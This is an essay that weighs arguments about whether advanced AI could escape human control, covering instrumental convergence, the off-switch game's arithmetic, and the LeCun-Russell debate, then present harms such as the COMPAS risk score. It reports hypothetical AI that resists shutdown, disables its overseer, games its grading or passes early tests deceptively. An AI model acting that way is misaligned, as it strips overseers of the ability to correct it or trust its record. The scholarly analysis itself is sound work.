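I. J. Good, a British mathematician, set out the first premise in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In the central passage, which the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, Good writes that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought somebody would more likely than not build one before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

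Good also thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose a machine takes a year to double its own ability to design machines. If the next doubling is no harder, it takes six months, the one after that takes three, and all the later ones are finished within two years of the start. If each doubling is twice as hard as the last, every one takes a year and there is no explosion. If each is three times as hard as the last, progress slows. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on an explosion, only on a machine that can outwit the people in charge of it. But a slow rise would give those people many more chances to notice a mistake, which is what Wiener thought control depended on.

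In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence narrowly, as roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He argues that a machine could have a great deal of that skill and use it to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island. Some philosophers would object that a very intelligent being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom answers that even if such truths exist and motivate whoever grasps them, a superb planner might lack the faculty for grasping them. His thesis is hard to refute partly because, as he explains in a footnote, it concerns only what is logically possible. It leaves open which goals developers are likely to produce.

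Omohundro, an American computer scientist, supplied the third premise. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The best-known illustration, from *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, permanently if they persist. It also has a reason to rob banks, because money would pay for chess books and tutors. It would resist a programmer who wanted it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

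### How strong the third premise has to be

The argument depends most on the third premise. Without it, a very capable machine with a bad goal could, like Wiener's bottle factory, do a lot of damage, but it would stop as soon as its owner told it to.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that people often defend a weak version of this premise and then rely on a strong one. Thorstad (2026) separates three claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*: that power would help an agent reach many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future. The first claim is easy to accept, but the argument needs the third. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other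 people's welfare.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes the same point about off switches. Staying on may help a machine achieve one goal but hinder its others, so nobody can predict what it will do without knowing all of its goals and how it weighs them. A catastrophe for humanity would also defeat a great many goals, including any that involve people's welfare.

Omohundro's own example supports this objection. He notes that the robot becomes a killer because nothing in its "simple chess utility function" counts against murder. The strong version is therefore most convincing for a machine with one simple goal. How far it extends to a machine with many goals depends on how much the machine stands to gain by setting some of them aside. Most people never have to weigh their scruples against a realistic chance of ruling the world, and police and courts help restrain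 the rest.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because people often can't tell which option gives an agent more power until they know what the agent wants. The claim predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. The third premise therefore depends on the first, because the further a machine surpasses people, the more seriously they have to take its reasons for seeking power.

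It is uncertain whether developers would give a machine a goal bad enough for this to matter. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagined a system that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, a language model already well behind the best, it refused on moral grounds. The refusal weakens the older view that programmers must write human values down as a formula and are bound to leave something out. It is much less reassuring about how a system will behave, because a system can describe what people value without aiming at it, and a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of what it would do if it controlled a laboratory.

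### Sociotechnical blindness, autonomy and the missing steps

Deborah Johnson of the University of Virginia and Mario Verdicchio of the University of Bergamo thought the argument went wrong much earlier, and published two versions of their criticism. In *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017) they worried that public fear of uncontrollable AI might impede research, and in *AI Anxiety* they traced that fear to three mistakes.

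Johnson and Verdicchio call the first one sociotechnical blindness. An AI program is lines of code that affect the world only as part of a sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people and institutions that build, run and maintain it. A trading program does nothing until somebody connects it to a stock exchange, and the exchange exists because people want to make money. In their view, Bostrom's scenarios are like a global stock exchange where programs go on trading after the investors and the companies behind the shares have disappeared.

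This is a good objection to any scenario in which machines carry on alone, because somebody has to run the power stations and replace broken chips, and a machine that killed those people would soon stop. But the argument that AI could escape control doesn't depend on people disappearing. A machine that relies on technicians has a reason to keep them working, by paying or deceiving them, for as long as it needs them. People can also be present at every stage without being in control, as they were when seven Starbucks employees handled the "tank" slogan. Investigators can use the objection to decide where to look for a failure of control, and where somebody might still have prevented it, but it does not rule out such a failure.

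The second mistake is a confusion about autonomy. Human autonomy is the capacity to decide, choose and act, which people associate with freedom and moral responsibility. When engineers call a machine autonomous, they may mean only that it has sensors, that it moves around like a robot vacuum cleaner, or that its programmers cannot predict exactly what it will do. Johnson and Verdicchio think Omohundro confused the two meanings. In their view, words like "drive", "goal" and "self-protection" are metaphors when applied to a robot, but Omohundro took them literally. They ask who put the knife in the robot's hand, since a robot can stab someone only if people gave it an arm and the software to control it, or at least the means to acquire them.

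One way to test this objection is to describe the chess robot without psychological words. Its program calculates how many games each possible plan would win on average, then carries out the plan with the highest number. Left running, the robot would win 100 games this year, but there is a 50% chance that its owner will unplug it before it starts. If it waits to play, the expected number of wins is 50. If it first spends a day blocking access to the plug, it loses one win but avoids being unplugged, so the expected number is 99 and the program chooses that plan. Nothing in the calculation resembles fear or a wish to live, so self-protection in Omohundro's sense needs only a goal and a planner. Bostrom had also found the word "drive" misleading, because almost everybody has a reason to file a tax return without having a drive to do it.

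However, the calculation also requires the program's model of the world to include the owner and the plug, and its list of plans to include one for blocking the plug. An ordinary chess program meets neither condition, since it can only move pieces, and no move on the board keeps the power on. The question about the knife is a strong objection in this case, and it counts against Omohundro's claim that drives will appear in sufficiently advanced AI "of any design". In 2017 it was a good answer to anyone who feared the systems of the day. But in 2026 companies give AI agents passwords, email accounts and authority over servers because the agents are much less useful without them, though Amazon gave Kiro that kind of power by accident.

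Johnson and Verdicchio's third complaint is that writers like Bostrom imagine an endpoint without the steps that lead to it. People would have to choose which research to fund, what to build, where to install it and which tasks to hand over. No future follows from the nature of computation alone. This is true, and it is a useful answer to talk of an inevitable takeover. But the three premises describe only what would happen if people built a certain kind of machine, and a long series of human decisions could lead to that outcome without anybody having chosen it. Johnson and Verdicchio also accept that as AI develops, human decisions will become more and more distant from what the machines do. If Good was right, machines would make some of the later design decisions.

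Their conclusion is less reassuring than the criticism before it. They write that "Inadequately bounded AI can go out of human control", and that for certain systems this possibility is already quite real. People may still be able to turn such machines off, but the more they depend on them, the more they will lose by doing so. They therefore want the public to worry about the people who invest in AI, design it and decide when it has had enough testing. The disagreement is more about whom to hold responsible than about whether control can fail. The two explanations are compatible, since a careless company could produce a machine that resists correction.

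### The coffee robot

LeCun and Russell debated the same question publicly in 2019. The debate began with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article in which LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". They wrote that animals evolved a survival instinct, but AI did not evolve and does not need one. Even in the worst case, they argued, robots would remain under human command. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the discussion that followed.

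Russell replied with a toy model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. However small the risk, the robot's best solution is to press the button. If the human has a 1% chance of switching the robot off, pressing the button raises the robot's chance of success from 99% to 100%, and the model includes no penalty for pressing it. Russell had given the robot no hatred, ambition or survival instinct, and he called the result a simple mathematical observation.

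LeCun understood the mathematics but thought it irrelevant. He wrote that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once the coffee has arrived. He argued that nobody competent would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards and a way to add more later, and he compared a machine without safeguards to a car without brakes. People could also attack a dangerous machine physically, he wrote, or build a second machine solely to defeat it. Zador added that killing people to get coffee is usually risky because other people retaliate, and that a robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation could protect its off switch with a force field. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he was trying to avoid.

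The reply about the coffee is weaker than it looks, because in Russell's model the robot presses the button before the coffee arrives. Bostrom had also considered goals that seem to have a natural end, such as making exactly 32 paper clips. A machine that maximises its chance of success could keep checking that it had made 32 good ones, and keep gathering resources for more checks, unless it had something better to do or the checks had too great a downside.

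LeCun's point about safeguards is better. In the example above, the robot gains one percentage point by disabling the human, so a penalty worth two points would stop it. Designers can often add a penalty for a particular harm once somebody has thought of it. Russell worried about the harms nobody has thought of, and his example was Facebook, LeCun's employer. Facebook had built a system to maximise clicks, which turned out to be the wrong objective for a platform that reached billions of people. LeCun had cited the same episode as evidence for his own side, because Facebook noticed the problem and changed the objective.

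By the end of the debate, the participants agreed on more than its tone suggested. LeCun thought they might agree that nobody can foresee all the consequences of an objective, so people must be able to change it and must do so when bad effects appear. He expected this to be easier with machines than with people, because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly. But the chess robot would have a reason to prevent that change if somebody tried to make it play checkers. Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was unwilling to accept even the remaining risk to humanity's survival. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, written later, expresses doubt that anyone changed their mind much.

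LeCun also objected that the discussion was about machines nobody knew how to build. Essentially no AI system was autonomous, he wrote. Developers trained systems in advance, and the systems then carried out their task without regard to the objective, so they had no way to depart from it on their own. He wrote that everyone in the discussion was "arguing about the sex of angels" until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine.

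### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell thought the mistake was to give a machine a fixed objective that it treats as certainly correct, not to build capable machines at all. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing had mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments as a way to keep thinking machines subservient. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines when a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off.

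The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action, which it can take at once without consulting the human. It can also switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human either approve it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to an action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, letting the human decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot therefore does best to leave its off switch alone. It doesn't need to be obedient or have a special rule about switches, because the human's decision gives it useful information about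 the action's value.

People make mistakes, however. Suppose the human judges wrongly with probability e, whichever kind of action it is. The robot then gets the +10 with probability 0.6 × (1 − e) and the −10 with probability 0.4 × e, so deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4. If the human is wrong more often than that, the robot estimates that it would serve them better by ignoring them.

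The limit of 0.4 equals the probability that the robot is wrong about the action because, with these payoffs, a robot that leans towards acting should defer only if the human is less likely to be mistaken than the robot is. As the robot becomes more confident, it gains less by asking and tolerates fewer human errors.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate at which deferring stops being better |
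|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The robot in the last row is certain, so it no longer has an incentive to ask. It gains nothing by asking even a perfect judge, and it loses by asking one who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that when a robot is certain, deferring is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. Russell's coffee robot is certain in this way because it never doubts that coffee is all that matters.

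A machine is sometimes right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. A machine that is overconfident about what people want is hard to correct, but the researchers also show that developers cannot solve this problem by making it as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no idea what people want is of no use to them.

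In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth shows that a little human error can be enough for an AI to do better by acting without asking. In one example, an assistant is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. It believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure she would like the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If her answer misleads the assistant more than about 1.2% of the time, or once in 80 answers, it does better to book without asking. People misspeak, change their minds and deceive themselves more often than that. The limit is far below the 10% in the table because a wrong yes gets her a hotel that is at worst slightly bad, while a wrong no can lose her a wonderful one.

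Neth's deeper objection is that specifying the right initial beliefs for the assistant may be as hard as specifying the right goal. Russell's proposal was attractive because developers would no longer have to specify the goal. But once human signals can mislead, whether the assistant defers to people depends on its initial beliefs about what they want. For example, an assistant that is 99.9% sure people would like an orange sky might not ask them first.

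Later versions of the game have added other difficulties. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the machine information that the human lacks. It finds that the machine sometimes does best to avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational, and that letting the two communicate a little can make the machine defer less. However, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports the original insight by proving that when people are imperfect, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

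All of these results also depend on the machine aiming at what is best for the human, and the reason for building an off switch was doubt that it would. Neth notes that today's language models do not obviously work this way, because nothing in their design plainly corresponds to weighing expected benefits. So the game does not provide a safety mechanism for current systems, but it does show an exception to the third premise, since not every capable machine with a goal has a reason to resist shutdown. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone but drops it when asked. A machine could likewise be disposed to keep working but stop on request, if developers knew how to train it that way reliably.

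### Overpopulation on Mars

The researchers who compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars assumed that very capable machines were many decades away, and that there would be time to deal with the dangers once such machines were in sight.

They had good reasons for the first assumption, but progress was much faster than they expected. The robots of 2015 had trouble with doors, but *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. In 2019 LeCun could say that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Today's AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The best score on a tier of especially hard problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was about 5% in July 2025 and, according to QbitAI's *The last high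 wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 97.6% by September 2026. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

Good's forecast failed in the opposite direction, so neither side has predicted timing well. People also tend to forget the sound part of the objection, that someone who plans for a technology decades ahead may plan for the wrong one. Omohundro and Bostrom mostly had in mind machines that maximise an explicit goal. Part of the early theory therefore doesn't fit the most capable systems of 2026 well, because they learned from enormous amounts of text and then from human and automatic feedback.

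Faster progress directly supports only part of the first premise. It shows that machines can overtake people at hard intellectual work sooner than most experts expected, but not that they will then improve themselves explosively. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, which is the beginning of the loop Good described. Nobody yet knows whether each improvement will make the next one easier to find.

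The other two premises are about what machines aim at, which benchmark scores don't measure. A system can prove a famous theorem and have no reason to avoid being switched off. Progress does affect the third premise indirectly, because more systems now meet its conditions. They make long plans, have models of the world that include the people supervising them, and can act outside board games. The second assumption behind the Mars comparison, that there would be time later, has also become harder to rely on.

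### Where the two sides stood in November 2026

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia (2026) reported the talk in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell*. Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. This fills a gap in the older argument, because Bostrom's thesis is only that bad goals are possible, while Christiano describes how ordinary training might produce one. To get from gaming a grader to taking over, the argument still needs the third premise, roughly that a system seeking high scores could best secure them by controlling whoever awards them.

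At the same event Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He had defended the third premise that spring in Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026), arguing that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. This is almost the same as Omohundro's argument, and Thorstad's reply that a reason to survive does not by itself give an agent reason to do whatever survival requires also applies to it.

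The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold the best-known opposing view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform societies because people and organisations were slow to change how they worked. They meant "normal" in this sense, not that AI was harmless or unimportant. They distinguished a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do, and recommended familiar means of control such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and fail-safes. They also doubted the paper clip story on practical grounds. A system would have to prove itself on minor decisions before anybody trusted it with important ones, and one that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail long before anybody let it run a factory.

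This is a good answer to the paper clip story as people usually tell it, and it partly resembles Johnson and Verdicchio's insistence on the steps in between. It is less convincing against a machine that understands what its testers want to see. Such a machine would have a reason to pass the early tests whatever its goal was, so a good record would be weaker evidence of safety than it is for a bridge or a drug.

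Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. The prediction has held so far, but only just. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions about a range of subjects. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from a lead of 20 in spring 2025.

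Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, though they do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, like mathematics, and on open-ended ones. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, so they urge governments to reform institutions and make societies more resilient.

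The two sides now disagree more about what would slow AI down than about what it can do. Hospitals, courts and government departments adopt new tools slowly, and if AI can gain much power only after they adopt it, people will have years to notice and correct mistakes. But Good's loop would take place in AI laboratories, which have adopted AI faster than almost anyone. If Christiano is right, the danger could arise there before the other institutions have had time to slow AI down.

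## Present harms and runaway scenarios: whether the division holds

By 2016, many American judges were already using computer-generated scores of how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. Banks, hospitals and employers used similar software. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Ryan Calo, a law professor, argued in Nature that October that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use (*There is a blind spot in AI research*, Crawford and Calo, 2016). They quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who thought that people feared clever computers when they should have feared stupid ones, which had "already taken over the world", an idea close to Achenbach's "superstupidity".

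One of their examples came from a 2015 study of software that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most situations, but it recommended sending home patients with asthma, who were at high risk. The hospital automatically sent these patients to intensive care, so its records rarely listed them as having needed further care, and the software learned from those records to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk.

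Crawford and Calo complained that there was no agreed method for assessing how such systems affect people over time. They proposed a "social-systems analysis", in which researchers would follow a system from the first idea to its regulation, consider everyone it affects, and ask whether it should be built at all. They wanted governments, foundations and companies to fund much more of this work.

Their article claims that systems in use were doing harm that few people studied, and that fear of future machines was partly to blame for the neglect. These claims need different evidence. They gave several cases of the neglected harm, but offered little to show that fear had contributed to the neglect beyond the observation that hypothetical situations had dominated the public debate.

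### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known of their cases is a risk score called COMPAS, sold by a company then named Northpointe. Defendants answer a questionnaire when they are booked into jail, and the software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and matched them with criminal records. It counted people as reoffenders if they were arrested for a new crime within two years, and treated any score above 4 ("medium" or "high") as a prediction that they would be. These figures come from the tables in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016):

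| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the third and fourth rows that the score was biased. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated risky, and white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to be rated safe.

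Northpointe, later renamed equivant, reanalysed the data and "unequivocally" rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. Its defence rests on the last row of the table, which shows that a medium or high score meant roughly the same thing whatever the defendant's race. A judge reading the score needs to know this. ProPublica replied that judges are the product's customers, and that the results look very different to a defendant wrongly classified as a future criminal.

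Both sides had their arithmetic right. Suppose 50 out of 100 people in one group will reoffend and 20 out of 100 in another, and a risk score flags 60% of the reoffenders in each. In the first group it flags 30 reoffenders and 20 other people, and in the second 12 reoffenders and 8 other people. A flag is right 60% of the time in both groups, so the score passes Northpointe's test. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who will not reoffend, or 40%, compared with 8 of 80, or 10%, in the second. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, no realistic score can make flags equally reliable in both groups while also wrongly flagging people and missing reoffenders at the same rates in both.

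The difference in reoffending rates is open to question because the data record arrests, not crimes. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the score will look more accurate for them than it is. ProPublica also made a data-processing mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the correct overall reoffending rate at 36.2%, not 45.1%. The correction hardly changes the error rates that ProPublica emphasised, but it changes the figures in the last row, which Northpointe relied on.

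ProPublica analysed scores, not judges' decisions, so its figures cannot show how many people stayed in jail because of a wrong score. They still show a failure of control, even though judges could overrule the software at any time. Courts across the country were using such scores, but a researcher who had reviewed the American studies told ProPublica that she could find no substantial research on whether the scores were racially biased. Courts can never get some of the feedback they need, because a defendant kept in jail has no chance to show that the score was wrong. Before the dispute, hardly anyone had publicly asked which kind of equality a risk score should provide.

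### Two camps, or four dimensions

Seth Baum, who runs an institute that studies global catastrophes, tried to reconcile the two camps, which he called "presentists" and "futurists", in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Presentists want attention to go to existing and near-term AI. Many are researchers who prefer to work on real systems and remember how badly early predictions of human-level AI turned out. Some futurists want to build such an AI. Others argue on ethical grounds that if all lives count equally, so do future lives, and there could be vastly more of those. Baum notes the irony that the same principle of equality leads people to oppose racial bias in the courts and leads some futurists to neglect it in favor of the long term.

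Baum wanted to replace this division with one between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who develop it to benefit society. Whichever kind of AI worried them most, those who care about society could then work together to change the habits of AI researchers and to promote policies that improve any kind of AI. This is sensible advice for building a coalition, but it does not help a funder who can afford only one project decide which to choose. Baum accepts that the allies would still disagree about which effects matter most.

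In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that the two sets of problems are also connected. Today's policies and research directions could limit what people can do about more advanced AI later. For example, a court that lets a company keep its scoring method secret makes it harder for the next court to demand an explanation of a more powerful system's decisions. In return, people who work on current problems could learn forecasting and contingency planning from those who study long-term risks.

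Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and questioned the labels. They found that writers used "near-term" and "long-term" to refer variously to when a problem arises, how advanced the AI is, and how speculative or severe the problem is. This led people to answer arguments that nobody had made. In 2016, for example, Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon.

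Prunkl and Whittlestone proposed four separate dimensions, each of them a matter of degree: the capabilities of the AI, how far into the future its impacts reach, how certain they are, and how extreme. Three cases come out like this:

| Dimension | Biased risk score | Market crash caused by trading programs | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Ordinary statistical software | Fast programs, which need not use AI | Far beyond those of 2020, and probably beyond today's |
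| Impacts | Within days for a defendant, but perhaps over generations if the errors entrench inequality | Within minutes, and often over the same day | In the future, and permanent |
| Certainty | Known error rates, but an uncertain effect on judges | Has already happened, as in the flash crash of 2010, but the next one is hard to predict | No precedent, and experts disagree about whether it is possible |
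| Extremity | Severe for anyone wrongly held in jail, in a system that scores many people | Very large sums of money, but seldom lives | Possibly everyone alive |

Only the takeover is at the far end of every row. The risk score uses the simplest technology of the three, but its effects could last longer than the crash's. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers were neglecting this combination, the long-term effects of existing systems. A case's position on one row can also change without the others changing. Since 2020 AI has come much closer to the capabilities that a takeover would need, but people still disagree about whether it could happen.

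The table leaves out whether a system resists correction. Broward County could stop using COMPAS tomorrow, and an exchange can suspend trading, without any resistance from the software. Only the takeover scenario involves a machine that works against the people correcting it, so the old division between present harms and runaway scenarios holds in this respect.

The division holds much less well for what happens before the resistance. The pneumonia software did well by its developers' measure but had learned something false and dangerous from the data, and many runaway scenarios begin the same way. A hospital that checks for such errors is practising a skill that the developers of a much more capable system would also need. Those developers would also have to cope with a system that, unlike the pneumonia software, had a reason to hide its errors.

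### Catastrophe without a takeover

A biased score and a takeover may also be connected more directly, if many present harms can together produce an outcome as bad as a takeover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI might cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. On the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically brought about by a superintelligence. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some further event causes an irreversible collapse.

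The two routes differ in how the damage spreads. A superintelligence would be a single source of damage to nearly every part of society at once, and each gain in its resources would make the next easier. In the accumulative case, many unconnected AI systems each damage one area, such as the news, the job market or computer security. These areas depend on one another, so damage in one makes the others worse, and each shock leaves society less able to recover from the next.

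Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake material has made rational public debate almost impossible, and mass surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Attackers then use AI to disable power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, protests turn into riots, and people no longer believe official information. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No AI system in the story pursues a goal of its own against human resistance, so rejecting the argument about chess robots and off switches does not yet give someone a reason to reject Kasirzadeh's argument.

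The story supports the accumulation hypothesis less than it seems to, because the final shock is so large. An attack that blacked out three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A better test would be a modest shock that would destroy a weakened society but not a healthy one. The claim that the collapse would be permanent also needs more support. Critics can point out that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is evidence that shocks can spread quickly, not that people cannot recover from them.

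Another objection is that nobody can track thousands of small interacting harms. Kasirzadeh treats this complexity as a reason to build better monitoring, with early warnings and simulations, but leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. Until somebody finds them, it will be hard to tell a society that is slowly approaching collapse from one with many separate problems. Also, not every present harm contributes to collapse. Courts using COMPAS could treat thousands of people unjustly for decades without making civilisation any more likely to collapse, and that injustice would still be worth fixing.

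The distinction does help in choosing policy. To prevent a decisive catastrophe, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation agreements. Accumulating harms call for many regulators, each watching one area and sharing what it finds, much as financial regulators look for risks that no single bank can see. A government that prepared for only one of these dangers could miss the other.

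### Does one worry crowd out the other?

The dispute intensified in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The following month *Nature*, which had published Crawford and Calo, took up their complaint in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editorial gives two main reasons. Depicting AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also lets a small, uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

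Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

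Headlines about catastrophe produced no measured fall in concern about immediate harms in the first or third study, though a fall would be expected if the two worries competed. The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. In the first study, they also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points. That increase was smaller in the third study and was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

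One result did point that way. In the second study, with 3,000 British and American participants, the headlines about catastrophe lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After the same correction, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the result is too strong to dismiss. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third study, with 4,800 Americans, partly to check such findings. The effect did not reappear, and the estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, well within the range of chance. The larger study deserves more weight, but it had no British participants, so it cannot rule out an effect in Britain.

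The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers forget about biased software or lost jobs, but they don't show what years of such headlines might do. Participants also only rated the dangers, so they could give both a nine out of ten without choosing between them. Crawford and Calo were worried about researchers and their funders, who have to choose. A legislator has a limited number of hearings, a foundation has a fixed budget and an editor has one front page. No one has tested whether talk of extinction takes any of these away from present harms. Baum mentions one case where it evidently did not. Many speakers at the White House's 2016 events on AI, which Crawford and Calo had helped to organise, urged people to concentrate on short-term concerns.

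Some campaigners who fear extinction have come to think that talking about it does not work. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children were the best at making people want to act, and messages about existential risk were the worst in every demographic group. The researchers therefore advise campaigners to use present harms to win support for rules that would also reduce the larger risks. This reverses the complaint of 2016, since campaigners would now use present harms to draw attention to future ones. The study measured how people responded to the messages, not what they did later, and some of the researchers work for advocacy groups that are planning a campaign.

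### How small a chance is worth scrutiny

Talk of catastrophe could still be a waste of time, even if it takes nothing away from other problems. The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought that Nature's editors had dismissed the subject far too easily. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he appeals to a basic rule of risk management, that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency room doctors follow this rule when they examine many patients with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home someone who is having a heart attack would be much worse.

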